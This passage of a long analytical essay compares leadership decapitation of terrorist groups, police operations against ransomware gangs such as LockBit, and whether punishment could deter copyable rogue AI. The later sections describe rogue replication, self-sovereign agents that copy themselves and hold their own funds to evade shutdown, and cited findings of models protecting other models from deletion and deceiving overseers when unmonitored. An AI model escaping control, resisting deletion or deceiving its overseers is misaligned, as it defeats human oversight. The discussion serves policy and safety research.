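- **Money.** There is no treasury, so attackers use their own savings or commit crimes to raise funds. The attacks of September 2001 cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000, according to the official American inquiry.
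- **Coordination.** Those attacks also required nineteen men to hijack four aircraft on the same morning, after some of them had spent months learning to fly. People who don't know one another can't plan that. Nor can anyone in a leaderless movement order a ceasefire, negotiate or stop members from killing people whose deaths discredit the cause.

Individual attacks can still be terrible. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, with help from a few acquaintances and no organisation behind him. But such movements struggle to repeat attacks on that scale and turn them into political gains.

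According to Jordan, Johnston argues that forcing a group to decentralise may weaken it by making it harder for its cells to communicate and carry out sophisticated attacks. Jordan replies that if a group was already decentralised before it lost its leader, its units have learned to work alone, whereas a hierarchy that breaks up under attack has to learn this while people are hunting its members. Clarke expects more extremists to copy the structures that have survived best.

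### Iran after Ali Khamenei

States write succession into law. On 28 February 2026, at the start of a war, an American-Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. Under Iran's constitution, the Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, chooses a new leader, so the office could continue without him. His son Mojtaba soon took over. According to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an Agence France-Presse report from June 2026, the son had never held a government position and was barely known to Iranians.

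The killing did disrupt how Iran is governed. The strike also injured Mojtaba. In August, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) reported that Israeli officials believed he was still badly wounded. Former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures told Perry that the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic system, might now dominate the main decisions. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, religious and civilian figures making decisions that one man had once made. President Trump said in June that the war had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of leaders.

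By December Mojtaba seemed to be gaining control, although he had still not appeared in public and communicated only in writing or through deputies. Azizi (2026) argues in *Tehran Games* that Mojtaba is consolidating power with the help of hardliners close to him. In August Mojtaba chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Guards during the war with Iraq in the 1980s, to run the council responsible for national security.

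Iran's policy changed less than its leadership. Mojtaba's messages have repeated his father's confrontational ideology. On 30 November Rezaei told CNN that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for Gulf oil, would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions. They include an end to fighting on all regional fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of the American naval blockade. The blockade is limiting Iran's oil exports, but that damage comes from the wider war and would presumably have occurred even if Ali Khamenei were still alive.

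Iran's experience fits Jordan's argument about bureaucracy, but it is weak evidence of how a secret group would cope with losing its leader. A state has territory, taxes, an army and laws that set out whom officials must obey, whereas a terrorist group has to settle its succession in hiding, often without any agreed procedure. Price's claim never covered states, so Iran's survival is not evidence against it.

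## The view that police should attack servers, money and trust

Police often know who leads a cybercrime group but can't arrest him. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024), in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, point out that many attackers live in countries unlikely to prosecute them, often ones that have not joined the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty. BushidoToken's *Analysis of Counter-Ransomware Activities in 2024* (2025) lists these safe havens as one of the three main reasons ransomware persists, along with the affiliate model and cryptocurrency payments, which victims can't reverse.

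Police still arrest suspects within their reach. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Spanish and German authorities dismantled a group called KillSec in 2026 and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16.

Action against one group achieves less if its affiliates can join another. In December 2023 police disrupted ALPHV, a ransomware group also known as BlackCat. Its rival LockBit publicly invited ALPHV's affiliates to join. *Unveiling the Fallout*, an analysis by the security company Trend Micro, found that 20 affiliates joined LockBit that month, about twice the usual number.

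Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, argue that arresting individuals in a large criminal market may simply help their competitors. These markets tend to depend on a few large suppliers of servers and support services, so those suppliers are better targets. Another reason to look beyond people is that some malware keeps working after police arrest its developers.

### How a ransomware group divides the work

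LockBit was the largest ransomware group until 2024. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, describe how its developers and affiliates shared the work. A typical attack went as follows:

1. The developers wrote the ransomware and ran the servers. These included a control panel where affiliates prepared each attack, a chat service for negotiations and a "leak site" for publishing stolen files.
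2. An affiliate got into an organisation's network, for example with stolen passwords or through a poorly protected remote-access system.
3. He gave himself an administrator's powers, disabled the security software and spread through the network.
4. He copied sensitive files, often with a tool that LockBit supplied, and then encrypted the originals so that the victim couldn't open them.
5. The victim negotiated through LockBit's chat service. Paying was supposed to buy a decryption key and the deletion of the stolen files. If the victim refused, the leak site named the organisation and could publish its data.
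6. If the victim paid, LockBit kept 20 per cent of the ransom and the affiliate received the rest. On a ransom of $1 million, that meant $200,000 for LockBit and $800,000 for the affiliate.

Stealing files as well as encrypting them, known as double extortion, puts pressure even on victims with good backups. In earlier research, Meurs and other colleagues found that victims were willing to pay 5.5 times as much ransom when the attacker had also stolen their data.

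Castaño and colleagues traced 19 Bitcoin addresses linked to ransom payments. A small part of each ransom went to addresses that LockBit probably controlled. The rest passed through two large collecting addresses, apparently belonging to cryptocurrency exchanges, before probably reaching the affiliate. Exchanges can block a transfer when the authorities ask them to.

The business also depends on trust between people who can't take each other to court. Affiliates rely on the developers to protect their identities and pay their share. Victims have little reason to pay unless they believe the key will work and the criminals will delete the stolen files. Police can damage this trust without locating any of the criminals.

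### What happened after 29 interventions

Meurs and colleagues used leak sites to study whether interventions against ransomware groups work. Their data cover 12,250 victims named by 134 groups up to March 2024. They searched for five types of intervention against each group and found 29 cases, most of them by governments and police. Arrests and sanctions make it riskier to take part. Freezing cryptocurrency and releasing free decryption tools reduce the reward, and taking down a leak site forces the group to rebuild it.

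In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had stopped or changed its name before the intervention. Sanctions came especially late. In the other 17 cases, the group still had an active leak site. After the intervention, it continued in eight of these cases, stopped in seven and reappeared under a new name in two.

| Intervention | Already stopped or rebranded | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
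| Arrests | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Freezing cryptocurrency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Free decryption tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leak-site takedown | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown with arrests, a decryption tool or both | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Takedowns, alone or combined with other measures, came before five of the seven closures. But nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts the team interviewed thought that taking down a leak site was merely symbolic.

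The numbers are too small to rank the methods. The paper's 17 groups are actually 17 interventions, and LockBit and another group, Cl0p, each appear twice. Meurs and colleagues also had no control group. They tested the seven closures against a baseline of zero, so they couldn't tell how many groups would have closed anyway. Ransomware brands often disappear without police action. One estimate they cite put the average life of a brand in 2022 at 70 days, although the groups that police targeted had usually lasted much longer.

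Some of the classifications are debatable too. Meurs and colleagues classed ALPHV as having continued because it was still naming victims when their data ended in early March 2024. It closed that same month in what SC Media called an exit scam, in which operators disappear with money they owe their affiliates. They classed Hive as having stopped after police seized its servers in January 2023. Hive's operators later said they had sold their software to Hunters International, which the study treated as a separate organisation.

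Leak sites are an imperfect measure of attacks because they omit most victims who pay. If more victims refuse to pay, the lists can grow even if the number of attacks stays the same. A takedown also removes the site researchers use to count victims, so a group that kept attacking without a leak site would look as if it had stopped.

The paper's summary says that groups which continued had fewer victims after an intervention, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143), and the periods before and after were of very different lengths. LockBit had 1,574 listed victims before its servers were seized and 19 afterwards, but the second figure covers only about two weeks. Cl0p's victims rose from 66 before the arrests of six people in June 2021 to 464 afterwards.

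Meurs and colleagues advise police to make frequent small interventions instead of waiting for one large one, and to vary their methods so that criminals can't prepare. The advice is plausible, since a takedown takes less time to arrange than an arrest. But they didn't compare groups that faced frequent small interventions with groups that faced rare large ones, and they call for more controlled studies.

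Meurs continued this research in a doctorate, working alongside Dutch police teams for four years. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* reported in 2025 that police had disrupted about half of the groups they targeted. The others usually continued with fewer and less prominent victims.

### The operation against LockBit

LockBit had 194 registered affiliates by February 2024. Data from its systems showed that the affiliates had prepared more than 7,000 attacks since June 2022, including attacks on over 100 hospitals and healthcare companies.

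On the evening of 19 February its sites went offline. An hour later they returned with a notice that Britain's National Crime Agency now controlled them. The agency had secretly entered LockBit's network in Operation Cronos, a joint investigation with the FBI and police from other countries. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* (2024) lists what they took:

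- the control panel, the leak site and the source code;
- the servers behind LockBit's tool for stealing files, which were in three countries, and 28 servers belonging to affiliates;
- more than 1,000 decryption keys, which police could give to victims.

The authorities also froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Police in Poland and Ukraine arrested two suspects.

When police seized LockBit's website, they kept its design, including the countdown clock the group had used to threaten victims, instead of putting up the usual simple notice. They spent a week publishing information about the group there. Affiliates who logged in to the control panel found a personal message saying that police had taken over and might contact them. Police also revealed on the site that LockBit had kept the data of some victims who had paid to have it deleted.

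With one countdown, the police promised information about the group's leader, who called himself LockBitSupp. He had offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his identity, and he doubled the reward in response. When the clock ran out, the police didn't name him but hinted that he had been talking to them. Many criminals were disappointed, but Trend Micro reported that within an hour people on the messaging service Telegram were suggesting he was an informer. He struggled to reassure his partners because two major cybercrime forums had already banned him.

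The police named him on 7 May as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The sanctions also made it legally risky for victims in those countries to pay him.

The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) gave criminals more reasons not to work with LockBit. Up to 114 affiliates had paid thousands to join and apparently never received a ransom. After an attack on a children's hospital in 2022, Khoroshev apologised and claimed to have expelled the affiliate responsible, but the man stayed and prepared another 127 attacks. Some victims who paid received decryption tools that didn't work.

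Khoroshev opened a new leak site within days of the seizure. He told officials in Fulton County, Georgia, that he would publish their documents unless they paid. He then removed the county from the site and claimed it had paid, which the county denied. Security experts told Krebs on Security that his threat was probably a bluff because he had lost most of the data when police took his servers. The National Crime Agency found that the new site also listed old victims and attacks carried out with other groups' software.

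By May 2024 the average number of LockBit attacks a month in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent, and the agency counted 69 active affiliates. The agency was judging its own operation, and the fall from 194 affiliates to 69 looks larger than it was because 46 of the 194 had never prepared an attack. But Castaño and colleagues cite an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that LockBit's revenue also fell by almost 80 per cent.

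On 1 October 2024, police arrested four more people linked to LockBit, including a developer and the administrator of a hosting service for criminals, according to Coveware's *Will Law Enforcement success against ransomware continue in 2025?* (2025).

In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into LockBit's rebuilt control panel and published its database. Of the 75 accounts, 62 were labelled "newbie". Usernames suggested that at least seven affiliates from before the takedown had stayed or returned. LockBit was now recruiting beginners through a scheme that cost $777 to join. The panel stored passwords in plain text. The group had survived, but it seems to have lost many of its experienced affiliates.

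LockBit was still operating in 2026 with a version called LockBit 5. In June it listed 26 victims in one week and 33 in the next, but from early August only four to ten a week, according to IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026). The listings are the criminals' own claims, and some may be false. Pogorelec reports that LockBit listed fewer victims each quarter in 2026 and had dropped out of the ten most active groups by the third. Affiliates who left after the takedown may have found new partners and seen no reason to return.

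Operation Cronos greatly reduced LockBit's income and importance but did not end the group. LockBit lost its servers, anonymity and some of its money within a few months, so nobody can measure how much of the decline came from the attack on trust. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) emphasises trust. The large number of beginners in the 2025 database supports this emphasis, since LockBit rebuilt its servers much more quickly than its reputation.

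### Drug markets and denial-of-service sites

Police had already tried attacking trust in online drug markets. These markets run on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides where users and servers are. In 2017 police closed AlphaBay, the largest such market, and many of its users moved to a rival, Hansa. They didn't know that Dutch police were already monitoring Hansa's server and collecting information about them.

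Meurs and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh of 220 sellers who moved to another market, Dream Market, after this operation. Some kept the cryptographic key that identified them to earlier customers. Most started again under a new identity and lost the good reviews that had persuaded strangers to buy from them. The study shows that the operation hurt sellers, but not how long total drug sales took to recover.

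Researchers have better data on services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. An unlimited subscription costs about $20 a month, and customers include teenagers who want to disrupt online exams or beat opponents in games.

In December 2018 an international operation seized the web addresses of 15 of these services. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the services was back within three days, at an address its owner had registered six months earlier. The new site was already among the world's million most visited. The number of attacks took about six weeks to recover.

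Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022 and May 2023. Vu and colleagues helped them choose the targets, then measured the results using traffic to the seized sites and four separate datasets on attacks.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer | No clear effect |
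| Time for attacks to recover | About six weeks | – |

Nearly half of the services hit by the 2022 operation never returned, and those that did attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before. The number of attacks fell but soon recovered. Two large services, which by their own figures accounted for more than half of all attacks, survived both operations, and new small ones opened. At least a quarter of the visitors to seized sites already knew of another service. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, so the 2022 operation may have caused only part of the fall.

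The second operation fits poorly with the advice to act often and on a small scale. It came less than five months after the first, and nine of the 11 services had already lost their addresses once. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed, leaving those who are ready to rebuild. They also acknowledge that wearing down the rest may take more rounds.

Some other measures targeted customers. In late 2017 the National Crime Agency began placing advertisements beside Google searches for such services, warning that the attacks were illegal. Over the next six months, attacks on British targets stopped increasing while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

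Cutting off payments also had mixed results. PayPal closed accounts belonging to these services in 2017, and their income fell sharply. They then switched to cryptocurrency, which is less convenient for customers but harder for companies to block.

### Harm to one group and harm to the trade

Because affiliates can take their skills elsewhere, judging the whole policy requires figures for all ransomware groups together.

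CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), a US intelligence assessment, found that reported attacks grew by 15 per cent in 2024, compared with 77 per cent in 2023, and credited police operations with the slowdown. But growth might have slowed anyway after the unusually large rise in 2023. New and rebranded types of ransomware appeared in the second half of 2024, and attacks picked up again towards the end of the year.

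Ransom payments are a better measure of how profitable the trade is. heise's *Ransomware attacks*, a report on Chainalysis's findings, describes a sharp fall in payments in the second half of 2024. Only one of the ten largest groups increased its income, and rivals no longer immediately took the place of groups that police broke up. But leak sites named more victims that year than ever before.

The lists have grown since then. Pogorelec reports figures from the security company Check Point showing that groups named 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record. Some 117 groups named at least one victim, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and 42 of them had never been seen before. The ten most active groups accounted for 49 per cent of the victims, down from 71 per cent at the start of the year.

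These records may partly reflect more victims refusing to pay. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 organisations and 40 per cent pay, so 600 appear on leak sites. If the criminals attack the same number the following year and only 20 per cent pay, 800 will appear. Listings will have risen by a third, but if the ransoms are the same size, the criminals will have earned half as much. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, notes that several well-known organisations rejected large demands during the quarter. Nobody knows how much of the increase this explains, and victims who don't pay can still suffer costly disruption.

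Supporters of attacking servers, money and trust can point to LockBit's decline, the fall in payments in 2024 and the smaller share held by the largest groups. They can also argue that ransomware would have grown faster without police action. Sceptics can answer that other groups replaced LockBit, that ransomware groups now name more victims than ever, and that attacks for hire returned to normal within weeks. There is good evidence that police can cripple a group they can't arrest. The evidence that they have reduced ransomware as a whole for more than a few months is much weaker, because better defences and victims' decisions also affect payments.

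The operation against LockBit would also be harder to repeat now because the largest groups have a smaller share. LockBit was responsible for about a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks in the year before its takedown. In the third quarter of 2026, the two largest groups, Qilin and The Gentlemen, together accounted for a quarter of the listed victims. Police could instead target services that many groups share, such as hosting companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, but groups are looking for ways around this too. One called DeadLock runs its leak site through programs on a public blockchain, a record kept on many computers, so police can't remove the site by seizing a single server.

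## The view that copyable AI escapes arrest and punishment

Police may be unable to seize DeadLock's leak site, but they could still arrest its operators if they travelled to a country willing to detain them. A rogue AI might have nobody running it, or nobody able to stop it. Some researchers conclude that threats of punishment would achieve little against such an AI, because laws are written for offenders who have one body and want to protect it. Their argument is stronger for some functions of enforcement than for others.

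### AI systems that answer to nobody

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls the threat "rogue replication". The term describes AI systems that can get and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut those resources down. METR treats this as one of two developments that could lead to AI systems taking power from people, along with AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold.

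The definition concerns ability, so a model could meet it without trying to escape. METR also expects rogue replication to require much more reliability than ordinary software tasks, because the system would have to avoid police and fraud investigators at the same time.

A smaller version may already be possible. In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the companies' own agents could have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work without any person knowing about it, and that they had a reason to do so. Those agents would presumably still run on the company's own machines, which the company could switch off once it noticed.

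Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper whose authors include the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, put more emphasis on money. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts online without continuing human involvement. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence.** It carries out tasks without a person supervising it in real time.
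- **Resource autonomy.** It obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so no single company or government can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability.** It can change its methods and tools when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels leading to that point. At the first level, an agent uses a sponsor's accounts, which the sponsor can close to stop it. At the second, the agent pays its own bills but still depends on one host, which can cut it off. At the third, the agent can start new copies elsewhere, and the usual methods begin to fail. At the fourth, it also adapts to the authorities' actions.

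A self-sovereign agent could be released deliberately rather than escape. Qu and colleagues assume that it pursues goals its developer chose, and that somebody might release one to make money or as an experiment. Partial versions exist, such as Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Its AI agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to pay for their operation and produce successor agents, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). Qu and colleagues consider such projects fragile because most have only one source of income.

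AI models have become better at copying themselves in tests, but it is not settled how well they would do outside them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the success rate in the British government's replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic found in October 2026 that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) replied that the experiments did not show self-replication, partly because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

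### Incapacitation

Prison works because a person can be in only one place. When police seize a computer running an AI model, they hold one copy, and any other copies keep running with the same abilities.

In 2015, Swiss police seized a program that had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes the program, an art project called Random Darknet Shopper that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online market. The police later returned it to its creators, along with everything else they had seized except the Ecstasy. They had no trouble finding the program because its creators were known and its purchases went to a gallery. Abbott and Sarch, who are legal scholars, worry more about autonomous programs that run on many computers and have no identifiable owner.

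For an AI copy, the time the system takes to replace it serves as the prison term in the formula for incapacitation. Suppose a swindler and an AI copy each commit two frauds a day. Jailing the swindler for five years prevents about 3,650 frauds if nobody takes his place. Deleting the copy prevents a quarter of one fraud if the system replaces it after three hours.

The numbers would be very different if replacement took months, or if the authorities could cut off the money and hardware that all the copies need. So the authorities could still incapacitate copyable AI in principle, but they would have to target the whole system.

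National borders make arrest and punishment harder. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that organisations of selfless agents with the same goals could spread across several countries and withstand action by any one state. Ransomware groups already benefit from safe havens, but their members risk years in prison if they leave. An AI system that sends a copy abroad risks losing only that copy.

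### When a penalty deters

Specific deterrence depends on an offender remembering the punishment. Neither a deleted copy nor a backup made before the deletion would remember it. Other copies might read about the deletion, but they would then be responding to another copy's punishment, which is general deterrence.

The authorities could retrain a captured copy, which might reform it but would leave the other copies unchanged. This is only a small disadvantage compared with imprisoning people, since prison doesn't seem to make human offenders less likely to reoffend.

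General deterrence is a greater loss. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of it in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, the threat of punishment deters an act if:

chance of punishment × severity of punishment > gain from the act

Becker's full version measures each outcome by its value to the offender, so it also covers people who enjoy or dislike risk.

Suppose a fraud would bring a gain of 100, the chance of punishment is 0.2, and punishment would mean a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, which is twice the gain, so a person who compares the two will not commit the fraud.

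Now suppose that an AI system with a backup is considering the same fraud, and that the punishment is deletion of the copy responsible. The system would lose 30 by restoring the copy and redoing its lost work. The expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6, below the gain of 100. Better policing can't deter the fraud, because even certain punishment would mean a loss of only 30.

This result assumes that the system values its project but not the survival of any one copy. Here, a system "values" what it acts to achieve or protect, whether or not it has feelings.

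### What a copy may value

Bostrom and Shulman call a goal non-indexical if it doesn't refer to the agent who holds it. "I must survive" is not such a goal, and two copies of an AI that both have it want different things, because each wants to save itself. If their goal is "the fund must reach $1 million", they want the same thing, and either can give way to the other without setting back the goal. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI with non-indexical goals produces a population of agents with identical motives.

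They also observe that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal would challenge any legal system that relies on punishing individuals. Human groups have found such people, including suicide bombers, but have to recruit and persuade each one. An AI system could instead copy a mind that is already willing.

A copy might instead care about itself but regard a restored backup as itself. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its interest in survival. On that view, a deleted copy loses only what has happened to it since the last backup. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of copied human minds, the economist Robin Hanson similarly suggests that a copy made for a few hours' work might see its end as something like forgetting those hours.

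The table applies these possibilities to the same fraud, with a gain of 100. The losses are invented for illustration.

| What the copy tries to protect | Loss if deleted | Expected loss at a 0.2 chance | Does the threat deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared project | 30 | 6 | No, even if punishment is certain |
| Itself, including a restored backup | 150 | 30 | Only if the chance exceeds two-thirds |
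| Itself, as the copy now running | 1,000 | 200 | Yes |

The middle figure depends on the age of the backup. If the system made one an hour ago, the loss might be close to 30. If the last backup is a year old, the restored copy would lack a year of memories and work, and the loss might approach 1,000.

A copy could also care about both the project and itself. Suppose it places some value on its own survival, in addition to the 30 the project would lose if it were deleted. At a 0.2 chance of punishment, the threat deters it once that added value exceeds 470, because 0.2 × (30 + 470) = 100. If punishment is certain, the added value only has to exceed 70. Better policing would therefore help deter a copy with even a moderate interest in surviving.

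A copy that cares only about itself has more to lose from deletion, and it has no reason to risk deletion for money that will go to other copies. The system would have the same problem as a criminal gang whose members all want a share of the proceeds while someone else takes the risk. But it might assign dangerous work to copies that don't care about surviving. A copy that fears deletion also has more reason to hide from the authorities or resist them, so making AI systems value themselves would be a dangerous way to make them easier to deter.

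Researchers know little about what current models would protect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. More recent research, cited in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), found models acting to prevent the deletion of other models, which suggests that some models may protect more than their own running copy. The calculation with a loss of 30 assumes that models would also accept their own deletion for a shared goal, which this research doesn't show.

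### Systems that expect deletion anyway

The threat of punishment may fail to deter even an AI that strongly wants to survive. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is at least as capable as humans and can carry out long plans independently. If an AGI's goals differ from its owner's, the owner has a strong incentive to switch it off or reprogram it, even if it has harmed no one. The AGI already expects this, so the threat of a further penalty adds little.

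Becker's condition can express this if the chance of punishment means the extra chance that the act adds. Suppose the authorities delete every rogue AI they find. A copy that values its survival at 1,000 has a 0.2 chance of being found if it stays quiet and a 0.25 chance if it commits the fraud. The fraud adds only 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to its expected loss, so a gain of 100 still makes the fraud worthwhile. A fugitive who already faces life in prison is in much the same position.

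Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and AGIs would both do better by keeping the peace, but each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other side does. They argue that giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would probably not solve this, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as the systems became more capable.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AGIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights. Humans and AGIs would both benefit from repeated trade, and each would lose those benefits by attacking the other. Property would also give an AI something that a court could take away.

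This could deter even a system that cares nothing for its individual copies. If the authorities would seize a fund worth more than 470 after a fraud but otherwise leave it alone, the expected loss at a 0.2 chance of punishment would again exceed the gain. Bostrom and Shulman likewise suggest that sanctions might have to target a group's goals when its members don't fear for themselves.

Courts would have to decide which copies a contract binds. If it binds only the copy that signed, the system could run up debts through that copy and then delete it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds an adult responsible for what he did when he was younger.

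Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal would not prevent every conflict. It also depends on humans continuing to have something worth trading, which they think could remain true even if AI became better at every valuable task. The proposal seems more suited to AI systems that operate openly than to those that have escaped, because a government is unlikely to let a rogue AI keep its money as a reward for good behaviour.

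### Punishing the people behind the system

Courts already punish companies, which, like AI systems, have no body to lock up. A fine works on a company because its owners and managers want to keep the money. Abbott and Sarch consider whether punishing an AI could work in a similar way.

Abbott and Sarch discuss an objection from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that punishment deters only those who can see the similarity between their own choices and those of someone who was punished. They accepted in 2019 that punishing one AI would probably not deter other AIs, because developers did not design those systems to respond to criminal penalties. But it could deter developers, owners and users, who would lose money if a court ordered their system destroyed.

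Asaro's objection is weaker now that language models can read about laws and reason about consequences. But whether knowing about a penalty changes a model's behavior depends on what the model values.

Abbott and Sarch still reject punishing AI because it would require radical changes to the law, could hurt innocent people who own or rely on the system, and might encourage the belief that AI deserves rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with broader civil liability. They see some value in expressing condemnation, which could reassure victims that the law takes their injuries seriously. Deleting one copy might provide that reassurance even if it prevented no further crime, although they warn against giving in to demands for revenge.

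The threat of losing their AI deters people only while they have something to lose. The former owner of an escaped AI loses nothing when the authorities delete a copy, and may be glad to see it go. Penalties for releasing a dangerous system or failing to secure it would be more useful. Large AI companies are easy to identify and have plenty of assets, so the case for deterring them is as strong as for other companies.

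The threat of punishment is weaker against someone who releases a system anonymously. Qu and colleagues expect some people to do this out of curiosity, ideology or malice, particularly if it costs little. They conclude that regulation would reduce the number of self-sovereign agents but not eliminate them. For the rest, they favour preventive measures, such as watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power and requiring a person to approve sensitive transactions.

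### Compensation

A victim who sues needs a defendant with money. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability lawsuit brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues cite the case as an example of how courts now handle harm involving AI by looking for a responsible person or company. They expect one to be harder to find if a system has changed its methods and produced new copies since its release.

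How much the victim can recover then depends partly on where the copies keep their money. Suppose one copy steals $100,000 and divides it equally among fifty wallets, each controlled by a different copy. A court that can reach only the thief's wallet recovers $2,000. If all fifty copies share a single wallet, one seizure could recover the full $100,000.

Qu and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which each copy has a private wallet but passes some of its surplus to a second wallet it shares with the developer. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because the money gives someone a reason to build the system. This would help victims, because the payments could lead investigators to a person with assets.

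Other designs would make recovery harder. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents that generate and seal their own cryptographic keys, so that even the person who launched an agent can't inspect it or sign in its place. If a court ordered that person to repay victims from the agent's wallet, he couldn't comply. The agent might also keep running after he died.

Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them and require them to carry insurance or post a bond. But the people behind a harmful agent could then use its legal status to avoid responsibility. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer making the agent's funds seizable and keeping some liability for anyone who helps deploy it or profits from it.

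Insurance would not help against a rogue AI that never registered, but seizing its money might. If the AI kept money at cryptocurrency exchanges, authorities could freeze its accounts, as happened in the operation against LockBit. To recover the money for victims, investigators would still have to trace it before the AI spent it.

### Informants and plea deals

Arrests also produce information. A suspect may give evidence in return for a lighter sentence, but this works only if he fears the sentence he would otherwise get. In the earlier example, a copy's project would lose only 30 if the copy were deleted. The project could lose far more if the copy betrayed the others, so a copy that cared only about the project would have no reason to cooperate with investigators.

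The authorities could offer a reward instead. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people could later compensate them for restrictions imposed for public safety. Such a promise might persuade a captured copy that wanted to survive, but only if it believed the authorities would keep it.

Investigators may not need a deal with a captured copy, because they can examine whatever records it holds and restart it from the same point many times to compare its answers to different questions. Bostrom and Shulman note that experiments on exact copies of a digital mind could reveal psychological vulnerabilities that all the copies share. A human informant can describe his partners, but studying him doesn't reveal their weaknesses in the same way.

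Such a capture would provide limited information. The copy might know very little about the others or keep its records encrypted. The rest of the system could change its passwords and move its money as soon as it noticed the loss. The captured copy might also lie. *Signals in the Noise* cites research in which models deceived their overseers when monitoring seemed inactive.

Police damaged LockBit partly by giving affiliates reasons to distrust its leader and one another. That method would probably be much less effective against copies that share a goal, because they have no reason to betray one another. But investigators could run a captured copy and use it to send messages to the others, who couldn't detect the deception from its style or reasoning. The copies could require a secret key to verify messages, though the captured copy might have the key too.

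## Why studies of terrorist groups disagree

Price found that terrorist groups ended sooner after losing a leader, Johnston found that governments were more likely to win, and Jordan found no significant effect on how long groups survived. They disagree partly because they counted different things. A more basic problem is that governments choose whose leader to remove, and when.

### How the choice of targets misleads

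In a drug trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, but governments go after leaders whose groups seem especially dangerous or are so badly run that informers come forward. How dangerous a group is and how well it is run also affect how long it lasts.

Suppose there are 200 groups, half of them strong and half weak. Left alone, 20 per cent of the strong groups and 60 per cent of the weak ones would end within five years. Removing a group's leader raises its chance of ending in that time by 10 percentage points, whether the group is strong or weak. The government worries most about the strong groups, so it removes the leaders of 80 strong groups and 20 weak ones.

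| | Lost a leader | Kept their leader |
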